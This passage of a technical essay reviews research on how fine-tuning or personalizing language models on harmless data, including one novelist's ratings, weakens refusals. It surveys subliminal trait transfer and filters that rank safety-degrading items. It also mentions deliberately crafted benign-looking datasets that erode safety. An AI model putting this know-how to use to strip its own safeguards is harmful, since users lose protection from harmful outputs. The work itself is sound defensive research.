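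He et al. suspect that the opening words are part of the explanation, because a model that learns to begin with "1. The first step is" becomes less likely to begin with "I'm sorry, but". They also compared the weight changes that different items produce in training. The changes from lists and math were slightly similar to those from harmful examples, while the changes from random samples were slightly opposed to them. Random samples still weakened refusals, so this similarity can't be the whole explanation.

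These models are old, but the effect appears in later ones. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used random samples as a baseline for a method of scoring items. Training on 1,000 random Dolly items raised Llama 3's harmful-compliance rate on HarmBench from 9.5 to 39.25 percent, and 1,000 random Alpaca items raised it to 15 percent. Each result is an average of three runs. Across three models, two datasets and three sets of harmful requests, the rate rose in 17 of 18 combinations. The exception was Llama 3's rate on the HEx-PHI requests, which fell from 8.6 to 6.6 percent after training on Alpaca.

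Dolly did more damage than Alpaca here, but less in the experiments on Llama 2. A service therefore can't assume that a dataset found safe for one model will be safe for the next. Storing the change in an adapter doesn't prevent the problem either. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school math problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did.

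A likely reason is that ordinary data trains the model to answer and never to refuse. Qi and colleagues found that adding 500 examples of refusing harmful requests to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8 to 19.7 percent, still well above its rate before fine-tuning. The model may keep the ability to refuse after such training but use it less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns a harmful request into a refusal, and that this explains why safety is both fragile and recoverable.

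*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) supports this idea with a different kind of experiment. A link between two models was trained on harmless tasks, while the receiving model was left unchanged. The probability that the receiving model began its answer with a refusal was 29 percent over the link and 84 percent when the models communicated in text. Forcing the answer to start with "Sorry" undid 95 percent of the link's effect. This is only an analogy for personalization, where training usually changes the adapter, but it shows how behavior can shift without the model losing the underlying ability.

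### How the user's data resembles the safety data

The original safety training also affects how much a file weakens refusals. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built their own safety-trained versions of Llama 2 because developers don't publish the full safety training of their models. They trained some versions on safety examples that resembled the later tuning data and others on examples that did not, measuring resemblance by the models' internal activations. Then they tuned every version on the same data and compared how often each complied with harmful requests.

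The versions with similar safety data usually ended up worse, by as much as 10.33 percentage points. The largest gap was in the 13-billion-parameter model after tuning on summaries of chat messages, with rates of 80.3 percent for the versions with similar safety data and 70.0 percent for the others. The same comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model gave 39.0 and 35.7 percent. Some of the larger model's gap may have existed before tuning, when its versions with similar safety data averaged 16.7 percent and the others 10.3 percent. The amount of safety data seems to matter more than its similarity. With the full set of about 7,700 examples instead of 5,000, the larger model ended at 53.3 percent.

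Hsiung and colleagues also grouped harmless Alpaca items by similarity and tuned Llama 2's chat model on 100 items from one group, mostly requests for lists. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 56 percent. Tuning on 100 items chosen because they resembled harmful examples raised it to only 41 percent. One person's documents are probably more alike than a random sample from a public dataset, so the random-sample results could understate the risk for somebody like the novelist.

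This seems to conflict with the finding that a common cue can confine what a model learns, but the experiments differed. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer questions they had been refusing, and a cue let the models limit what they learned. Hsiung and colleagues used ordinary questions, and they suspect that the model fitted too closely to one narrow kind of answer. Training on data from a user with narrow interests could therefore be safer in one respect and riskier in the other, but neither study measured both effects in the same file.

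Wang and colleagues showed on three models that people can also deliberately build datasets in which every item looks harmless but training still weakens refusals.

### What happened to personal reward models

Dong and colleagues provide evidence from personalization itself. They tested a separate model for each user, one pooled model for everybody, a model that receives the user's ID with the prompt, and models that learn shared and personal preferences together. One of the joint methods predicted preferences best, outperforming separate models by up to 6 percent.

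To look for side effects, the researchers took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on users' comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher reward. The table shows the results for separate models before and after this training.

| Dataset | Whose preferences | Comparisons with any disagreement | Accuracy on users' choices | Safety score | Reasoning score |
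|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with opposite tastes | 100% | 51% → 66% | 92% → 82% | 84% → 77% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight simulated users | 87% | 62% → 77% | 92% → 88% | 84% → 83% |
| TL;DR | Five people comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 49% | 65% → 65% | 92% → 93% | 84% → 84% |

The paper reports a loss of up to 20 percent on safety and reasoning, but in its detailed results, separate models for each user lost at most 10 points. The losses of 20 points or more came from the pooled model and the model with user IDs, both on P-SOUPS, where their safety scores fell from 92 to 70 percent. The pooled model isn't personalized. It was trained on choices from people who wanted opposite things, and neither it nor the model with user IDs predicted those choices better than chance. Some of the reported loss therefore probably comes from contradictory training data, which a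 single consistent user would not produce.

Dong and colleagues explain the differences between datasets by how much there was to personalize. The people who compared Reddit summaries mostly agreed, so the model could already predict most of their individual votes, and training on them barely changed its scores. In P-SOUPS, users disagreed about nearly everything by design, so fitting the model to any one of them required a large change.

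That can't be the full explanation, because accuracy rose by 15 points on both P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, while safety fell by 10 points on P-SOUPS and 4 on Personal-LLM. The users' preferences presumably matter too. P-SOUPS rewards particular levels of expertise, detail and style, whereas the simulated users in Personal-LLM are existing reward models, which may already favor safe answers.

It is hard to say how much of this would happen to the novelist, because the main comparison used at least 1,000 training samples and she has 200 comparisons. In a separate test on new users, one further pass of training on 300 comparisons did not improve a pooled reward model, whose accuracy went from 74 to 72 percent. A service that trains that lightly may learn little of her taste and do little harm. If it makes many passes to learn more from her few comparisons, it risks the problem that *One Adapts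 to Any* (2026) describes, in which a reward model trained only on one user's feedback overfits and amplifies extreme preferences.

Real users are also less consistent than simulated ones, so some of their votes will cancel out. And these scores are for reward models, so they don't show how often an assistant using those models would answer a harmful request.

Stored memory can cause a similar problem. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compares how assistants respond to the same harmful requests with and without harmless memories of the user. It describes cases where the memories lead the model to infer a good reason for the request and answer it. For example, an accurate and harmless note that the user writes crime novels could make a question about a real neighbor's window lock look like research for a book.

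### Data with no visible sign at all

In all these cases, a reviewer could at least see what the data had in common, such as votes against refusals or answers in lists. Subliminal learning is the extreme case, where a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes named cats as its favorite animal, although there was no mention of cats in the sequences. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B.

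A content filter can't catch this, since there is no content to flag. But researchers disagree about what the effect requires. Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model. They theorize that when two models start from the same weights, learning to imitate one output of the teacher also makes the student more like the teacher in other ways. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) supports this with an experiment. A student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75 percent accuracy on a task missing from its training, while one with different starting weights reached 9.5 percent, about the same as without any training from the teacher.

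*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, reports transfer between small models that shared neither starting weights nor architecture. It also reports transfer without low-rank adapters (LoRA), which contradicts the claim that LoRA causes the effect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that the effect is strongest when models share a base model, but that there is decent evidence of transfer between different base models. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data removes the signal.

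The novelist's own chapters don't meet the usual requirements, because no model with a hidden trait wrote them. But a model did write the answers she rates. If it was the shared model, the answers come from a teacher that refuses normally. If it was her adapted model, and that model had already become less inclined to refuse, the service would be training her next adapter on the output of a model with that trait and the same base. None of these studies tested that loop. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that hidden traits can also pass through the selection of data, which is closer to what a user does when choosing between answers. A service can at least record which version of the model wrote each answer, so that if a version turns out to be unsafe, it can retrain the adapter without that version's answers.

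## Ranking items by their likely effect on the model

Training on some harmless items weakens a model's refusals. Researchers call such items *safety-degrading data*. To find them, several methods rank a dataset's items by the likely effect of training on each, so that a service can drop the highest-ranked items and train on the rest.

### LARF, step by step

Li and colleagues call their method Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF). It uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next.

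LARF begins by finding the layer that most affects refusals. Li and colleagues had an uncensored model write 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as ones about killing time. They multiplied one layer's weights by 1.1 and counted how many instructions the model refused, then did the same with 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8. The sensitivity of layer l is

$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha) - c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

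where c⁺ and c⁻ are the numbers of refusals with the layer strengthened and weakened by the fraction α. The highest value in Llama 3 8B was 370, at layer 13. This means that the strengthened model refused 37 more instructions than the weakened one at α = 0.1, or 74 more at α = 0.2.

Next, LARF needs examples of refusing and complying. Li and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and paired each with a refusal and with a harmful answer. They ran all 200 texts through the model, recorded the chosen layer's activations at the last token, and averaged them separately for the refusals and the harmful answers. An item d with activations r(d) then gets the score

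$$s(d) = \cos\big(r(d),\, r_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(r(d),\, r_{\text{refusal}}\big)$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity. A high score means that the item's representation at this layer is more similar to that of a harmful answer than to that of a refusal.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (4, 3) for harmful answers and (3, 4) for refusals. Three of the novelist's items might score as follows.

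| Item | Activations | Similarity to harmful answers | Similarity to refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of twelve ways to open a chapter | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A paragraph about a character's childhood | (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| A one-line correction of a date | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

If the service drops only one item, it drops the list. Without the subtraction, it would have dropped the paragraph, which is close to the average for harmful answers but also close to the other average.

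Subtracting the similarity to safe answers also matters in practice. In one comparison, He and colleagues ranked Alpaca items by similarity to harmful examples alone, using a different measure of similarity. The 100 lowest-ranked items did slightly more damage than the 100 highest-ranked, with harmful-compliance rates for Llama 2 of 53 and 47 percent. When they also subtracted the similarity to safe answers, the rates were 4 percent for the lowest-ranked items and 67 percent for the highest-ranked.

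LARF's ranking predicts damage well for the highest- and lowest-scoring items. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca items, Llama 3.1 answered 39 percent of HarmBench's harmful requests, compared with 18.5 percent after fine-tuning on random items and 3.5 percent before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring items, it answered none.

### Three other ways to score an item

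He and colleagues compare the weight changes that items cause. The gradient g(z) of the training loss on item z determines how a training step on z moves the weights. If the model takes one small step on z with learning rate η, its loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

$$\eta\; g(z)\cdot g(z')$$

So if z′ is a harmful answer and the product is large, training on z also makes z′ more probable. The score of z is the product of z's gradient with the average gradient of ten harmful answers, minus the product of z's gradient with the average gradient of safe answers to the same ten requests. Later papers call this method Bi-Anchoring. It uses only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing.

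Gradients describe the update itself, while activations describe only how the model represents the text. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, He and colleagues' activation ranking placed the less harmful items higher. Llama 2's harmful-compliance rate was 18 percent after training on the 100 highest-ranked items and 47 percent after training on the 100 lowest-ranked. With their gradient ranking, the rates were 53 and 19 percent, respectively. The activation ranking used the last layer and no refusal average, so LARF might have done better.

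Rankings based on gradients can also be wrong. When Li and colleagues used Bi-Anchoring on Alpaca with Llama 3.1, the 1,000 highest-ranked items did less damage than random ones. The HarmBench rate was 12.5 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for random items. They also point out that an attacker could write answers whose first ten tokens look safe.

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns the ranking by giving every item in the dataset a weight and adjusting the weights during a trial run. One copy of the model trains on the weighted items and a large set of safe examples, while a second copy trains on the weighted items alone. If the first copy fits an item worse than the second does, the item probably conflicts with the safe examples, and its weight goes down. Most of the paper's experiments used a version that needs less computation, which omits the second copy and lowers the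 weights of items that the first copy fits badly.

*DataShield*, from June 2026, bases its score on an explanation of why tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. It argues that the tuned model still recognizes harmful requests but has become more compliant in general. To test this on Llama 3 8B, the researchers measured two directions in its activations: a harmfulness direction, which separates harmless prompts from harmful ones, and a compliance direction, which separates harmful answers from refusals. The two were almost unrelated in the middle layers. After tuning on harmless data, the activations for harmful requests moved clearly in the compliance direction and only slightly along the harmfulness direction, and harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate groups.

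This fits the earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, but it is still a correlation in one model. A stronger test would be to shift the tuned model's activations back along the compliance direction and check whether refusals return.

The DataShield score measures how far an item would pull the model in that direction:

$$c(d) = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot v$$

Here v is the compliance direction scaled to length 1, h(y′) is the average activation over the answer in the item, and h(y) is the average activation over the answer the model would have written itself. An item scores zero if the two answers are the same.

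Generating the model's own answer for every item is slow, so DataShield uses the activation at the end of the prompt in place of h(y). The paper supports this shortcut with a correlation above 0.9 between the scores and a language model's ratings of compliance. But the correlation is between dataset averages, so it does not show that the shortcut is accurate for a single item.

DataShield picks the layer that best separates harmful answers from refusals. In the three models where LARF chose layers 13, 13 and 18, DataShield chose the next layer each time (14, 14 and 19). LARF uses the output of its chosen layer, so the two methods may be using the same activations but numbering the layers differently.

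### Cost and access

Li and colleagues measured the computing resources needed to rank all of Alpaca with Llama 3.1 on A100 graphics processors (GPUs). *DataShield* reports the resources needed for 10,000 Alpaca items with Llama 3 on the less powerful L40 GPU.

| Method | Reference data | Access to the model | All of Alpaca | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARF | 100 harmful requests with both kinds of answer, 110 harmless instructions | Activations, and weights it can scale | 0.5 hours, 1 GPU, 18.4 GB | 0.17 hours, 1 GPU, 16.6 GB |
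| DataShield | 100 harmful requests with both kinds of answer | Activations | Not measured | 0.5 hours, 1 GPU, 16 GB |
| Bi-Anchoring | 10 harmful requests with both kinds of answer | Gradients | 3 hours, 4 GPUs, 27.8 GB each | 3.5 hours, 1 GPU, 31 GB |
| SEAL | About 50,000 to 112,000 safe examples | Full training | 6 hours, 8 GPUs, 36 GB each | 40 hours, 2 GPUs, 38.5 GB |

The DataShield paper criticizes LARF for the computation needed to search for a layer, but in the paper's own measurements LARF is three times as fast as DataShield. The search also needs to run only once for each shared model. At 10,000 items in ten minutes, the novelist's 252 items would take about 15 seconds, plus some extra time for her long chapters. Computing time is therefore no obstacle to using either method on every update.

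SEAL is poorly suited to regular updates. It learns a weight for each item it has seen but no rule for weighting new ones, so the service would have to repeat the training whenever the novelist added feedback.

All four methods need the model's weights. A company that adapts a model through another company's interface can't run them on that model, but it could try ranking its data with an open model. The 100 Alpaca items that He and colleagues selected using Llama 2's activations also damaged Llama 3 8B. Its harmful-compliance rate rose to 57 percent, compared with 26 percent with random items.

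### What removal achieves

A service would remove the worst 1,000 items and train on the rest, rather than train on those items alone. Removing them helps much less than the ranking results suggest. Li and colleagues took 10,000 items each of code, medical and math data, removed 2,000 from each either at random or by LARF score, and trained on the remaining 8,000. The table shows harmful-compliance rates on DirectHarm4, a set of requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation that are especially good at exposing weakened refusals.

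| Model | Removal | Code | Medicine | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Random | 28.00% | 29.25% | 18.75% |
| Llama 3 8B | LARF | 22.00% | 28.75% | 18.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 14.50% | 11.00% | 14.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LARF | 10.25% | 10.25% | 14.50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random | 37.50% | 25.75% | 26.25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LARF | 31.50% | 20.50% | 25.50% |

LARF lowered the rate by 2.7 percentage points on average, and by less than one point in five of the nine cases. The rates are multiples of a quarter of a point, which fits a test of 400 requests, so the difference for Llama 3 on medical data comes to two requests. The results with larger models were just as uneven. On medical data, LARF lowered the rate from 56.5 to 55.75 percent for Llama 3 70B and from 26.25 to 20.25 percent for Qwen2.5 72B.

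LARF never did worse than random removal, and the models' task scores stayed within one point. The other methods were less dependable. With Llama 3.1 on medical data, the rate was 18 percent after SEAL's removal and 20.5 percent after Bi-Anchoring's, compared with 11 percent after random removal.

Arithmetic explains part of the gap between how well a filter ranks items and how much damage it prevents by removing them. Suppose the damage from a file is the sum of small contributions, and the worst fifth of the items contribute twice the average. That fifth causes 40 percent of the damage, so removing it leaves 60 percent, while removing a random fifth leaves 80 percent. Even a filter that finds exactly the right items therefore leaves three quarters as much damage as random removal.

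*DataShield* reports larger reductions from the same procedure on Alpaca and Dolly. When Llama 3.1 was tuned on Alpaca, DataShield's filter lowered its rate on DirectHarm4 from 61.75 to 32.5 percent, and LARF lowered it to 39.5 percent. With Dolly, filtering lowered Llama 3's rate from 79 to 60 percent, still far above the 12.75 percent it had before tuning. The starting figures come from training on all 10,000 items, and the paper doesn't compare filtering with random removal, so some of the reduction may come from training on less data.

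That effect can be large. Shen and colleagues tuned models on parts of a dataset in which about one fifth of the items were potentially harmful, then had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of a model tuned on the whole dataset. Keeping a random 20 percent of the items improved the safety result by 15.2 points, while keeping the 20 percent that SEAL ranked safest improved it by 14.2 or 14.5 points, depending on the model that did the ranking. When they kept 80 percent, SEAL's selections improved it by 15.7 and 19.1 points, compared with 5.0 for random selection. On harmless data, the two methods did about equally well. GPT-4 preferred the answers to HEx-PHI's harmful requests 52.6 percent of the time after SEAL's selection and 53.5 percent after random selection.

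Some of the published tables also appear to contain errors. In DataShield's removal results, two rows of three figures are identical for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 to the second decimal. Li and colleagues report the same 18 rates for SEAL's highest-ranked items as for its lowest-ranked ones, which separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce. The most useful evidence is the direct comparison of LARF with random removal, which supports a modest benefit.

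### Scoring a comparison

All of these methods score a prompt with one answer, while much of the novelist's data consists of two answers and a vote between them. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) adapted this scoring to comparisons in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model that its developer had trained on 378,341 comparisons using direct preference optimization, which doesn't require a separate reward model. Before this training, the model answered almost no harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Afterward, it answered 7.6 percent of them.

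Xiao and Aranguri represent a comparison between two answers as the average activations of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. They score the comparison by the cosine similarity between this difference and the direction from refusals to harmful answers. Unlike a content classifier's score, this score changes sign if the user prefers the other answer.

Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring comparisons, about 8 percent of the data, lowered the rate to 2.9 percent, compared with 6.7 percent after random removal. When only the top 3,000 were removed, the rate was 5.1 percent. Removing the top 3,000 identified by a simpler method, in which a language model rated how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one, lowered the rate to 3.5 percent.

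The simpler method could work because the highest-scoring comparisons were mostly openly harmful requests where the compliant answer had won. The novelist's vote about the window lock differs because neither answer is toxic. Xiao and Aranguri also built their direction from 150 requests that the trained model had begun to answer, so their method needs a model that has already gone wrong. A service could use it after a failed test to find the comparisons responsible. To screen comparisons before training, the service could instead derive the direction from known refusals and harmful answers, as DataShield does, but neither paper tested that combination.

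Xiao and Aranguri also tried reversing the votes on the 30,000 comparisons instead of removing them, which lowered the rate to 1.7 percent. However, the model's accuracy on school math fell from 72.5 to 68.2 percent, and it refused more harmless requests. The "votes" in their data were GPT-4o's grades, so reversing them corrected a machine's mistakes, whereas reversing the novelist's votes would invent opinions she doesn't hold.

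### Using the scores on one person's data

Removing the top-ranked items can badly distort a small file. A score like Xiao and Aranguri's would probably put most of the novelist's 22 votes against refusals near the top, because in each she chose a response that complied over one that refused. If the service removed the top fifth of her 200 comparisons, it could remove all 22 and keep her three votes for refusals, and the reward model would then learn that she prefers refusals.

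Removing a fixed share of items also takes as much from a harmless file as from a harmful one. The service could instead remove only items above a fixed score. LARF and DataShield compare every item with the same reference answers, so scores for different users' items are comparable if the model is the same. SEAL's weights have meaning only within one dataset. The published tests all removed a fixed number or share of items, so a service would have to find its own cut-off score.

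The filters may also remove what the user wants. In Li and colleagues' tests with Llama 3, the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca items had answers more than twice as long as average, and 516 of them had answers in point form, compared with 276 in an average thousand. DataShield ranked brainstorming and open questions as risky, and classification and questions about a given text as safe. A novelist who asks for plot ideas and likes long lists would lose the examples that best show her taste. If nearly all her items are of this kind, the ranking can do little to separate them, and removal will probably help even less.

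None of these five papers trains an adapter on one person's data. The experiment by He and colleagues is the closest in size, with 100 items, but they selected those from all of Alpaca, which is far more varied than one writer's file. Until somebody tests removal on single users' data, a service would do better to use the scores to decide which items a reviewer reads first.

Adding examples of safe behavior doesn't require removing any personal data. Shen and colleagues compared SEAL with adding safety examples amounting to 2 or 3 percent of the dataset, or five to eight extra items for the novelist. On their partly harmful data, when GPT-4 compared answers to HEx-PHI's requests, it preferred those from models trained with the added examples 64.5 percent of the time for Llama 3 and 62.9 percent for a second model, Merlinite. The figures were 69.3 and 61.5 percent with SEAL, and 77.3 and 64.9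 percent with both methods. On harmless data, they saw no advantage from the added examples. The 500 refusals that helped in Qi and colleagues' test would outnumber the novelist's 252 items, so the service would be training mostly on its own data.

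## Reading one user's ratings as a whole

The novelist voted against the refusal in 22 of her 25 refusal pairs. Whether that is a lot depends on how other people vote on similar pairs. Her ratings are refusal-skewed if she votes against refusals more often than a stated reference group does. A service can check this from the votes alone, without access to the model's weights.

### How people usually vote on refusals

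Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find out what a set of votes rewards without guessing in advance. Their paper, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (ICLR 2026), applies it to seven datasets of comparisons.

The method starts from text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. For each comparison, the researchers subtracted the embedding of answer B from that of answer A. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses this difference into 32 numbers and rebuilds it from them. On average only four of the 32 are nonzero per pair, which makes each number more likely to stand for one recognizable contrast, such as the use of emojis. Each nonzero number is positive if A has more of the feature and negative if B does.

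To describe each feature in words, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs with large values of that feature and asked what set the answers apart. A second model used the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped any feature whose labels did not correlate significantly with its values.

Only the last step uses the votes. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

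where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The weight β measures how strongly the feature goes with winning when the answers are equally long. It is a correlation, so the feature need not be the reason for the vote. The table gives the feature closest to refusing in each dataset, with its effect converted to a change in win rate.

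| Dataset | Feature closest to refusing | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 points | 23% |
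| Tulu 3 | Fulfills requests that break content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 points | 15% |
| Community Alignment | None | | |
| Reddit | None | | |

On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two models, refusing had the largest effect of any feature. Answer A's win rate was 31 points lower when A refused than when B did. If the refusing answer wins a share q of the votes, then q − (1 − q) = −0.31, so q is about 0.345 and roughly 65 percent of votes go against refusals. In HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, annotators tended to vote against answers that went along with harmful requests.

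*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) found a much stronger dislike of refusals on the same website. It analyzed almost 50,000 comparisons and found that a refusal on ethical grounds beat a normal answer only 4 percent of the time. Much of the difference is probably due to how the two studies define refusal. Movva and colleagues' feature appears in 16 percent of pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8 percent, so the feature also covers milder reluctance. Their estimate also holds length constant and leaves out ties.

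Disliking refusals is therefore normal, at least on a site like LMArena, and a service that flagged everyone who usually votes against refusals would flag most of its users. It has to look for users who vote against refusals more often than similar users do. The HH-RLHF result suggests looking mainly at requests that the model should refuse, because some groups of raters do prefer the refusal in those cases.

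### What a thousand votes did to a reward model

Movva and colleagues also trained a reward model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on the LMArena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a successor to the benchmark that Dong and colleagues used. The model picked the right answer on 8.9 percent of the safety questions, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The researchers then reversed the votes on the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. In those pairs, one answer typically declined a toxic request and the other fulfilled it, and voters had almost always chosen the one that fulfilled it. After 1,000 reversals, accuracy on safety rose 37 points to 46.2 percent, and the other scores stayed within the margin of error. The two LMArena releases they used are named for 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, so even after filtering, the reversed votes were probably a small part of the data.

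The new model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. But the experiment gives a strong reason to count votes on justified refusals separately, because a few of them can matter more than everything else in the file. It is less informative about the novelist, whose votes are about mild requests.

### Building the measure

The service first has to find the refusal pairs. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes a way to label answers that takes little compute. A short answer with a phrase such as "can't help" counts as a refusal, and a substantial answer without such phrases counts as compliance. If refusal phrases appear alongside more than 200 characters of text, a language model labels the answer. The phrase list has to suit the model, though. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 92 percent of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason, while 92 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's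 gave an ethical one.

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) had two language models label refusals in public chat logs, and the models agreed on 89 percent of answers. Random labeling errors make a skew look smaller than it is. A judge that consistently labels cautious answers as refusals is a bigger problem, because it could make a skew appear where there is none. Labeling cost about 30 cents per 1,000 answers. At that rate, labeling both answers in each of the novelist's 200 comparisons would cost about 12 cents.

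Technical refusals, such as "I can't access live data", should not count, since a vote against one has nothing to do with safety. Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labeled answers to tell technical refusals from ethical ones. Voters also disliked technical refusals, but less than ethical ones.

The service then uses a classifier on the prompt to sort the requests into those the model should refuse, harmless ones it refused by mistake, and doubtful cases. Suppose the three refusals that the novelist preferred were all of openly harmful requests, and her other 22 pairs were about scenes like the window lock. She then voted against all 22 mistaken refusals and none of the three justified ones. Another user could also vote against 22 of 25 refusals, but with all 22 of them justified, and training on that user's ratings would directly reward harmful answers.

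The reference group should be people who use the same product, see answers from the same model version and make similar requests. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer to a similar prompt. With the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal lowered that rate by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in traffic selected for risky prompts. Across three successive versions of GPT-4, the drop shrank from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. Leaving a conversation is not the same as voting, but I expect votes to vary with traffic and model version too, so a rate from LMArena is a poor substitute for one measured on the service's own users.

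Comparisons between users also need to account for what they request. In Kireyev's data, the raw gap for a model called Koala shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjusting for prompt content. People who send risky prompts are more likely to leave regardless of how the model answers. Comparing a crime novelist with the average user without a similar adjustment would be the same mistake.

Finally, a vote against a refusal may really be a vote against a short or unhelpful answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance. To allow for this, the service can fit a model to the reference group's votes that predicts the probability pᵢ of an ordinary user voting against the refusal in pair i,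 given the type of request and the length and quality of both answers. With vᵢ equal to 1 for a vote against the refusal and 0 otherwise, the user's excess over n pairs is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i - p_i)$$

Suppose the predicted chance that an ordinary user votes against the refusal is 65 percent for 12 of the novelist's mild pairs and 80 percent for the other 10, where the refusal was a single line. An ordinary user would then vote against 15.8 of the 22 refusals on average. The novelist voted against all 22, which is 28 percentage points more than predicted. Using 65 percent for every pair would have put the excess at 35 points.

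Adjusting for quality can also hide a real skew. If the quality score comes from a reward model that rates every refusal as a bad answer, the user's votes against refusals will look like votes against poor quality. The score should cover only things like accuracy and clarity.

### Personal weights for single features

Movva and colleagues used another method to measure how one person differs from the rest. They gave each annotator in Community Alignment, a dataset with many votes per annotator, a personal weight for each feature. The weights varied most for prose versus bulleted lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18 percent preferred prose.

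They then estimated personal weights for this one feature from 1 to 16 of an annotator's conversations, starting from the shared weight and moving away from it only as far as the votes justified. With 16 conversations, predictions of the annotator's other votes improved by 1.1 percent. The gain is small, but the same calculation for a refusal feature would give a service the estimate it needs here, one that stays close to the average until there are enough votes to move it. The researchers did not try it on refusals.

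Movva and colleagues also chose which features could have personal weights. A service could let the weights for style vary by user and fix the weight for refusing at its shared value, so that no number of votes against refusals would change it. I prefer this to trying to catch every skewed file, but it requires a reward model built from named features, and they acknowledge that models without them may predict votes better. A personal weight for directness could also lower the scores of refusals.

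### Twenty votes out of twenty

How large an excess has to be before it is suspicious depends on how much honest users differ from one another. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 65 percent of votes go against refusals, and one user votes against 20 out of 20. If all honest users share the same 65 percent tendency, the probability of this is

$$0.65^{20} \approx 0.00018$$

or about 180 honest users in a million.

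Now suppose each user has a personal rate p, and that these rates follow a Beta(6.5, 3.5) distribution. The average is still 65 percent, and about two thirds of users have a rate between 50 and 80 percent. The probability of 20 out of 20 is the average of p²⁰ over all users:

$$\mathbb{E}[p^{20}] = \prod_{k=0}^{19}\frac{6.5+k}{10+k} \approx 0.011$$

That is about 11,200 honest users in a million, roughly 60 times as many. Most of them dislike refusals much more than average, so 20 out of 20 is not unusual for them.

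| Votes, all against refusals | Honest users per million, if all are alike | Honest users per million, if they vary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 116,000 | 172,000 |
| 10 | 13,500 | 53,800 |
| 20 | 180 | 11,200 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 1,700 |

If 100 of a million users are steering and all of them vote 20 out of 20, about 36 percent of flags would be correct if all other users are alike, and less than 1 percent if they vary. More votes are of limited help, because they make it more certain that the user dislikes refusals, but many honest users dislike them too. The probability of a record like the novelist's, at least 22 out of 25, is 1 percent if all users are alike and 11 percent if they vary.

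The baseline matters just as much. If votes went against refusals 90 percent of the time, which Pasch's results make plausible for outright ethical refusals, a user would have a 12 percent chance of voting against refusals 20 times out of 20, even if all users were identical.

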